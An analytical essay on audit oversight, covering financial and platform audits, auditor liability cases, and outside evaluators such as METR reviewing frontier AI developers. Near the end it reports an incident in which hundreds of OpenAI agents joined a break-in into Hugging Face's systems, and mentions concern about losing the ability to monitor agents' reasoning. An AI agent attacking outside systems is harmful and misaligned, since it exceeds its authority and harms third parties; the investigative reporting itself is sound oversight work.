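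The United Kingdom has abandoned its plan for a stronger audit regulator. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, a government-commissioned review by John Kingman concluded that the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, was not fit for purpose. Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* (2026) reports that he criticized the council for lacking clear legal authority and not being independent enough. Successive governments planned to replace it with an Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority with more power over auditors and company directors.

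The previous government shelved the necessary bill in November 2023, and Labour revived it after taking power, according to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms*. In early January 2026 a minister announced another delay. Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) reports that the government dropped the bill about two weeks later to promote growth and reduce companies' administrative burden. The minister also argued that audits and their regulation had already improved, according to AB Magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform*. He may be right, but much of the evidence for better audits comes from inspections by the Financial Reporting Council, the regulator the bill would have replaced.

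## Published reports, liability and penalties

Even if politicians weaken an auditor's overseer, the auditor may still have to answer directly to the people who rely on its work. If its reports are public, outsiders can compare them with other evidence. If the law allows it, the state can fine an auditor that wrongly clears a firm, and people harmed by the report can sue.

### Who publishes, and who warns the authorities

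Even when the law requires a public report, the audited firm usually publishes it. The firm can then choose when and how to present the findings, as Wirecard did with KPMG's special audit, and a duty of confidentiality may stop the auditor from correcting the firm's account.

Readers also need to know what the auditor examined and how, who paid, and what the auditor could not check. The table compares three regimes in which the audited firm hires the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online-safety law, requires yearly audits of very large platforms. New York City requires yearly bias audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The last column covers financial audits.

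| | Online platforms (EU) | Hiring software (New York City) | Listed companies (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | The platform | The employer | The company |
| Scope and method | The elements audited and the method | The source of the data and the results for each group | A standard description, plus the hardest judgements |
| Auditor's ties | A declaration of interests | Not required | Fees for the audit and other work |
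| Limits | Reasons for any missing opinion | The number of people whose sex or race is unknown | Any limit that prevents a clean opinion |
| What authorities learn | The platform sends them the full report | Nothing automatically | The auditor must report some uncorrected illegal acts |

A platform must publish its report within three months, according to EU Reporter. The public version can leave out confidential information, much as AI developers can redact outside evaluators' reports.

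Financial auditors sometimes have to warn the authorities themselves. Under a 1995 US law, an auditor who finds a probable illegal act must tell the company's managers and audit committee. If the act materially affects the accounts and the company does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not do so, the auditor must send its report to the SEC by the following business day. The law protects auditors from private lawsuits over these reports. In the EU, auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers must promptly tell the supervising authority about serious breaches of the rules the company operates under, threats to its survival, or their own refusal to sign its accounts.

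These duties make auditors more likely to report what they discover, but they also give a reluctant auditor another reason not to look closely.

### Audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year at their own expense. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. For each legal obligation, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The platform can refuse to make them but must publish its reasons.

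The most important obligations, in Articles 34 and 35, are also the vaguest. They require platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, reviewed the first 19 audits, of which EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17. These risks had no settled benchmarks, so most auditors checked whether the platform had documented its procedures. Three of them, for example, recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

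Auditors disclaimed, or declined to give, an opinion on these articles for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. An industry group to which the large audit firms belong had advised members to do this in many cases where the European Commission was already investigating the platform. It said this was because the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

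The stated reason is weak because every auditor works with incomplete evidence and can say so in the report. The Commission investigates where it suspects a violation, so auditors who follow the advice give no opinion where readers most need one.

The consulting firm FTI ignored this advice in its audit of X, formerly Twitter. It gave X negative opinions on systemic risk while the Commission was investigating the same obligations. FTI found, among other faults, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected these risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment.

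X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 companies and services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had other reasons, and some EU audit rules require rotation, but the switch looks very much like opinion shopping. X (2025) published BDO's 86-page report, which includes an appendix on the tests BDO performed, their timing and their results, so an auditor can disclose its method in detail without answering the main question.

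In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the firm, itself a DSA auditor, compared the first two rounds.

| Opinions on individual obligations | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The improvement may reflect better compliance, but the second round also included new platforms, and X had replaced its most critical auditor. Auditors were most willing to find fault where the rule was specific. For example, platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to contest the decision. In the second round, 43% of reports gave a negative opinion on this duty.

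The overall opinions are much less informative. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative one, because a single failed obligation is generally enough. Suppose an auditor checks 40 obligations and each has a 6% chance of a negative opinion, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.94⁴⁰ ≈ 92%

A platform with one minor fault therefore gets the same overall opinion as one with many serious faults. Auditors also disagree about how to treat investigations. KPMG found that Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the Commission's many investigations. X received a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although it had received no negative opinion on any individual obligation.

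Results for the same platform can also change abruptly. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of negative opinions of any platform in the second, although it kept the same auditor. Part of the jump may come from KPMG's method, which applied the auditor's single opinion on each article of the law to every obligation in that article.

The latest reports came out in late 2026, though some platforms had not published theirs by 1 December. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. This suggests that a critical auditor does not always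 lose the client, but publishing a negative opinion did not make Pornhub comply.

Publication does let outsiders notice what a report omits. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, read X's three yearly risk reports on itself and found that none assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, producing at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Her criticism came too late to protect the people in those images, but it gives the Commission a specific omission to address.

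The Commission began evaluating the whole law on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The article does not list audits among the evaluation's topics.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The main result is the impact ratio:

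impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can show a large disparity without failing any test. Applicants, journalists and lawyers have to judge the ratio themselves, which they can do only if the employer publishes it.

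Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent student investigators to the websites of 391 employers soon after the law took effect. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used software the law covers, and others could argue that a human still made the decision. An employer with embarrassing results can therefore easily avoid publishing them, because outsiders cannot tell whether it had anything to audit.

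Missing audits are easier to spot in the EU than in New York City because the European Commission names the platforms that must be audited. KPMG could therefore report that the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit by December 2025. New York could require every large employer to declare whether it uses software covered by the city's audit law. The city would then know which employers should have published audits, and a false declaration would itself be an offence.

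The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

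### Auditors as gatekeepers

Publication works through people who read the report and can act on it. Where readers have little power, the law can instead make the auditor pay for a bad report. The law professor Reinier Kraakman set out the theory in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, such as an auditor's signature. Kraakman argued that the law should hold gatekeepers liable only under four conditions:

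- Practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper's own incentives to prevent it are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can reliably prevent it, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Audits paid for by the client often meet the first two conditions. The managers of a nearly bankrupt company may not care about a future fine, and their auditor wants to keep the account. The third condition is harder to satisfy, because a company can look for another auditor. If strict auditors fear lawsuits but one lenient auditor has too little money to be worth suing, violators will hire the lenient one. Liability therefore works better when the company cannot freely replace its auditor.

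The fourth condition depends on how much of the harm the auditor expects to pay for. Suppose an extra test costs an auditor 100,000 and makes it one percentage point less likely to miss a violation that would cause 50 million in harm. The test prevents 500,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. An auditor who expects to pay 10% of the harm would save only 50,000 in damages and skip the test, while one who expects to pay 30% would save 150,000 and perform it. Liability for a fraction of the loss can therefore be enough, but courts in many countries have ruled that most people who rely on an audit cannot sue the auditor for carelessness.

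### Who can sue

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court considered a lender's claim against the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. The firm had certified the 1923 balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 numbered copies because it knew the importer would show them to banks and other creditors. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the importer was insolvent, and its accounts included about $700,000 in debts from invented customers. Ultramares relied on the balance sheet, lent the importer money and lost it when the importer went bankrupt in January 1925.

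Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that the auditor owed no duty of care to a lender it had no contract with. Otherwise, he wrote, a careless mistake could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a new trial on the lender's fraud claim. An auditor may commit fraud by certifying accounts without genuinely believing they are correct, and very flimsy grounds for its opinion could be evidence that it did not believe them.

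Cardozo's concern was reasonable, because any number of people can read an audit report and lend any amount based on it. But the concern applied less well to this case, since Touche had prepared the copies for lenders to read. Some American states have since let people sue an auditor for carelessness if it knew that they, or a small group they belonged to, would rely on its work.

Congress also showed in 1933 that a law can limit the risk without abolishing the claim. Investors who buy newly issued shares can sue the auditor if the accounts in the offering documents were materially false. They don't have to prove that the auditor meant to deceive them, but the auditor isn't liable if it made a reasonable investigation. Only these investors can bring this claim, they can't recover more than the offering price, and they have to sue within a fixed period.

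Britain's highest court took a similar view to Cardozo's in *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo held shares in Fidelity, an electronics company whose accounts reported a profit of £1.3 million. It bought more shares, took over the company, and later sued Fidelity's auditor, Touche Ross, for carelessness, claiming that Fidelity had really made a loss of more than £400,000.

The House of Lords ruled that the auditor owed Caparo no duty of care. It reasoned that the law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the managers, not so that an investor can decide whether to buy more shares. To establish a new duty of care, a claimant had to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the relationship with the auditor was close enough, and that imposing the duty was fair, just and reasonable.

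After these decisions, the audited company has the clearest right to sue for a careless audit. It is unlikely to sue while the managers who wanted a clean report still run it. Often it sues only after it has failed and an administrator has taken over, as at Wirecard.

### The breast-implant cases

Unlike lenders, the women who received Poly Implant Prothèse's fraudulent implants had suffered or risked physical injury, and their number was limited by the number of implants sold. Even so, French courts have disagreed for more than a decade about whether TÜV Rheinland, which certified the manufacturer, owes the women compensation.

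A French court found the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed the decision in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to return their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had to inspect the manufacturing process but not the implants themselves.

In February 2017, in a German woman's case against TÜV Rheinland, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. The company's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), reports this part of the ruling but omits the court's statement that a notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if there is evidence that a device may not meet the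 requirements. The court left it to national law to decide when a notified body must pay damages, and the woman lost her case.

In October 2018, France's highest court threw out the 2015 decision that had cleared TÜV Rheinland and ordered a new hearing, Reuters reported. The company continued to say that the fraud was "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018). In February 2021, appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence disagreed, saying TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel the manufacturer had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made, DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports. They awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women.

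The judges' point is persuasive, because an auditor could have compared the two figures without opening an implant. But the comparison required the purchase records, which the EU court had ruled an auditor generally did not have to read. A duty that begins only when there is evidence of a problem gives a certifier a reason not to look for that evidence.

In May 2023 the highest court wholly or partly overturned three appeal decisions and sent the matter to another court in Lyon. It had already rejected some women's claims for good. French criminal courts had also found that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the manufacturer's fraud, but this doesn't settle whether it was also careless.

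More recent rulings favour the women. In January and June 2024 the highest court held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced visits, or visits prompted by the circumstances, that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). The EU's 2017 regulation requires unannounced visits, which makes the duty clearer for future cases.

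The delay also reduces the deterrent. The 2021 award came almost 11 years after inspectors discovered the fraud. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, €3,000 paid after 11 years costs the certifier about as much as €1,050 paid immediately.

### Small fines

Government penalties can come sooner than damages, but they are often small. Prager Metis audited FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, costing investors billions of dollars. The SEC accused the firm of failing to understand the extra risk created by FTX's relationship with Alameda Research, a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive also controlled. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $745,000 penalty, which Scholl calls insubstantial.

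Prager Metis's $745,000 penalty is less than 0.1% of even $1 billion in losses. For deterrence, the more relevant comparison is with the profit on the audit. If an auditor has a 5% chance of exposure, a penalty of that size outweighs an expected profit of only about $37,000. Prager Metis also had to hire an independent consultant and accept limits on new audit clients, so the settlement cost it more than the fine. The SEC accused it of negligence, not of knowingly helping FTX, which may justify a smaller penalty.

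Prager Metis agreed to pay another $1,205,000 in a separate case about its independence, according to Thomson Reuters. The SEC said that the firm's contracts for more than 200 engagements included indemnification clauses, which required the client to cover certain auditor losses. If the client reimburses the damages, the auditor has much less to lose from a false clean report, at least while the client can afford to pay.

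Germany fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard, less than Prager Metis's $745,000. Albert reports that Britain's regulator fined BDO, X's new auditor, £6.5 million in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. By comparison, Scott and Jahangir report that the Commission has fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The DSA lets the Commission fine an auditor that gives false answers to its questions, but sets no penalty for a careless audit opinion.

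### Objections to heavier liability

Audit firms argue that heavier liability would drive auditors out of the market. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American accounting firm, went bankrupt in 1990 while facing numerous lawsuits. Because courts sometimes mistake bad luck for carelessness, even careful auditors may raise their fees or refuse the riskiest clients, the ones outsiders most need audited.

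The size of this danger depends on how the law divides the loss. American courts could once make an auditor pay all of investors' damages when the company was bankrupt, even if its managers were mostly to blame. Since 1995, an auditor that did not knowingly break federal securities law has generally had to pay only in proportion to its blame. After Wirecard, Germany raised its limit on damages for a merely careless audit of a listed company from €4 million to €16 million, and removed the limit for gross negligence. Rules like these keep a single honest mistake from destroying an audit firm but still expose a reckless firm to much larger damages.

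Researchers have found mixed evidence on whether lighter liability makes audits worse. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, studied companies that went bankrupt before and after the United States reduced auditors' liability in 1995. After the change, auditors were less likely to have warned that the company might fail, though other conditions also changed in those years. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability*, found no evidence that audit quality fell when British audit firms adopted a legal form that shielded their partners' own money.

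Auditors may also respond by writing defensively. If the law punishes them for missing a violation but not for making a false accusation, their safest course is to accuse almost every firm. In the invented industry, where 200 of 1,000 firms violate the rules, most of the accused firms would then be compliant.

| Auditor | Violators it faults | Compliant firms it faults | Chance that a faulted firm violates | Chance that a clean firm violates |
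|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 10% | 64% | 7.2% |
| Defensive | 90% | 50% | 31% | 4.8% |

The defensive auditor's clean reports are somewhat more reliable, but its accusations are wrong more than two thirds of the time. Regulators would waste effort on compliant firms and might start to ignore critical reports. In the DSA audits, defensive auditors instead declined to give opinions on obligations under investigation. A law can discourage both practices by protecting auditors who report a suspicion in good faith and by requiring specific evidence for every negative opinion or disclaimer.

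The hardest problem to solve by raising damages is that many auditors could not pay them. In the earlier example, an auditor stood to gain about 1.2 million from covering for a client, and with a 5% chance of exposure it took a loss of 25 million to deter it. If the audit firm is worth only 10 million, a court can award 25 million or 2.5 billion and the threat is the same. Deterring the firm would then take a chance of exposure of at least 12%:

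1.229 million / 10 million ≈ 12%

Compulsory insurance would compensate more of the victims, but it would also make the auditor less afraid of a lawsuit unless the insurer checked its work or charged careless auditors more. In *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004), the law professor John Coffee proposed making auditors pay whether or not they had been careless, up to a multiple of the revenue they earned from the client. If the fee is 1 million and the limit is ten times that, the auditor could again lose at most 10 million. Coffee's limit would make the risk easier to insure, but to deter this auditor, backchecks, inspections or protection for whistleblowers would still have to raise the chance of exposure from 5% to more than 10%.

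## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

Fines and damages have so far played little part in checks on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside evaluators, who test these models or review a developer's safety claims and practices, usually work by agreement with the developer and negotiate what they may see and publish.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has the deepest access of any outside evaluator. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers as informal pilots. The companies had given METR some non-public access and free computing, but none had formally committed to continuing.

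In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would also expand evaluators' access. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October.

### Anthropic's terms

METR now has evaluators embedded at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on AI risks,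 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

The AI evaluator METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic says it cannot veto a finding, but it has a contractual right to redact specified information from the published report. This includes customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

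Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | What a narrow investigation needs | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge in public | Not announced |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the middle tier | METR |

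SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has to approve the review before it is released, so readers of a favourable review cannot tell whether Anthropic would have released a harsher one. If half of all such reviews were unfavourable and a developer blocked half of those, the public would see 50 favourable and 25 unfavourable reviews out of every 100 written. Only a third of the published reviews would then be unfavourable, instead of half. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a review, and it has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after this one.

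These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA explains that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms, which asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

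Anthropic's terms meet much of what METR requested on publication and openness. Private interviews are harder to provide, because even an employee whom the company encourages to talk to METR may hesitate to criticise a manager if the company can find out who spoke.

According to CNA, researchers and evaluators had also complained that AI companies could influence independent reviews by restricting publication or controlling access to sensitive information. Anthropic addressed much of the complaint about publication by giving up its veto. But it still chooses its evaluators and grants them access voluntarily, so METR has no independent right to access.

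The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. In an update on its security, METR (2026) disclosed that in March one of its researchers had put an AI-written program online with a flaw that silently switched off its login check. An attacker stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models, and attackers later probed METR's systems more widely. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information, although some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle. An evaluator with access to several rival developers would be an attractive target, so companies can reasonably negotiate over its security.

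### METR's assessment of November 2026

The most detailed example of METR's work at Anthropic is an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This work began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the assessment on 5 November. This speedup matters because dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors.

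METR had unusually good access. This included test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, internal surveys and records of how much code staff produced, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key employees. By agreement, these interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

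METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from an index Anthropic uses to combine its models' scores on many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

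METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train the models, had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of it, but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR discounted some of Anthropic's evidence. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and may exaggerate real progress. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly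 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team disagreed about parts of the evidence.

### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any nonpublic information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

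METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal for such important questions. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces METR's summary in German, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR to have weighed the evidence sensibly as well as reported it honestly.

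This disclosure is close to what the SEC recommended after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. Readers can learn from it that they are missing evidence, but it cannot replace that evidence.

Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models themselves, but only Anthropic can provide scores for its unreleased ones, which matter a great deal. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still claim that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that claim untenable. Anthropic also provided most of the other evidence, and two of its researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for METR. If an internal database had been wrong, METR would have had few independent records to check it against, though there is no sign that anyone falsified anything.

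Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

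Publishing the evidence could itself do harm, which is a better reason to redact it than ordinary trade secrecy. But Anthropic would want to hide the same information for commercial reasons alone, so readers cannot tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. A second reviewer, such as a government body with security clearances, could read the full report and, without publishing the redacted evidence, state whether it supported METR's conclusions. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

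The October terms might have led to a different result, because they limit redactions to narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, while the November assessment let Anthropic remove anything non-public. Much of the evidence about why research has accelerated presumably falls outside those categories. METR's embedded team should be able to publish more of it if Anthropic interprets the categories strictly. But if Anthropic adds a broad category for anything that might help a competitor, the new redaction right will be little narrower than the old one.

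### The companion review

On the same day, METR published a review of the statements about automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had seen the public report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

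In August Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. METR's estimate that progress had doubled may look like a contradiction, but it compares the present with the past. Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it. If progress is now 2.0 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be:

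2.0 / (2.0 − 0.8 × 1.0) ≈ 1.7

Both statements could be true on these figures. The dates also differ, since the August report covered events only up to 15 July, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). METR's criticism must therefore rest on more than the headline numbers. KSL reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates, so outsiders can't judge how serious the understatement was.

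Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. She read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and argued that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. An evaluator can thus argue that a developer has crossed a warning threshold, but the developer interprets its own policy and decides when to announce its answer.

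The assessment also came out shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Readers tend to trust a finding more if it embarrasses the firm that allowed the audit. This finding might worry governments but attract investors, who may like a company that makes two years of progress in one. That doesn't make METR's estimate wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the estimate as an admission against Anthropic's interests.

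### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. Its *Updates* page reports that METR received commitments of about $71 million in the six months before mid-August 2026. An evaluator with that much funding from donors does not need fees from AI companies to pay its staff.

METR still receives something of value from AI companies. According to its *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (units of AI model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Access also lets METR answer questions that other researchers can't, which presumably helps it attract donors and staff. If a developer withdrew access, METR would lose much more than the cost of the tokens.

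An evaluator can be tempted to soften a report even if it cares only about public safety. Let *B* be the extra good that a blunt report would do now, *F* the good the evaluator expects to do with future access, and *c* the chance that the blunt report will cost it that access. Softening the report then seems worthwhile when

*c* × *F* > *B*

Suppose that a blunt report would prevent 10 units of harm and future access would prevent 50, but being blunt carries a 30% chance of losing that access. The evaluator would expect bluntness to prevent 10 units of harm and sacrifice 15, so it would tone the report down. The more good it thinks it can do inside the company, the stronger this argument becomes. The same argument will apply next year, because there will still be future access to protect, so the evaluator may never be willing to be blunt.

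Working in the developer's offices could also bias an evaluator without the evaluator noticing, even if the developer makes no threats. Working for one side biased the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment in a similar way.

Publicity offers some protection. If Anthropic expelled METR after a harsh report, journalists and politicians would probably notice, which makes expulsion less likely and so lowers *c*. But a developer could retaliate less visibly by answering questions slowly or letting an agreement expire. A legal right of access would be a stronger safeguard if it covered the quality of the access as well as entry to the building.

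METR's record gives some reassurance, because it has criticised Anthropic's reasoning and Anthropic has tolerated the criticism. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Its criticisms included Anthropic's use of a staff survey with too small a sample and badly chosen questions. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access three months later.

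The same review shows how evaluators come to depend on developers' goodwill. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen only through other joint work with Anthropic. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 had weaker terms. METR assessed the risk that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, would act against the wishes of the developers using them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

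But the pilot let companies withdraw silently and made redactions hard to contest, and the published report omits some unflattering claims. Silent withdrawal creates much the same problem as opinion shopping, because a company that expects a bad result can leave before anyone reads it. Readers of a report on four companies would not learn that a fifth had dropped out. An evaluator may have to offer such terms to persuade rivals to join a first pilot, but it should at least disclose how many companies started.

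### OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the incident. METR published its findings on 26 August, reporting that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR's president, Chris Painter, later submitted written testimony about the incident to the U.S. Senate.

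METR lists this investigation among its unpaid work. Hugging Face could see only the attack's effects on its own systems, while METR and Redwood could study how the agents had behaved inside OpenAI's systems. The investigation shows that a developer can let outsiders look into a damaging failure and publish the results within weeks.

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability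 to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that remaining employees would take the dismissals as a sign that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

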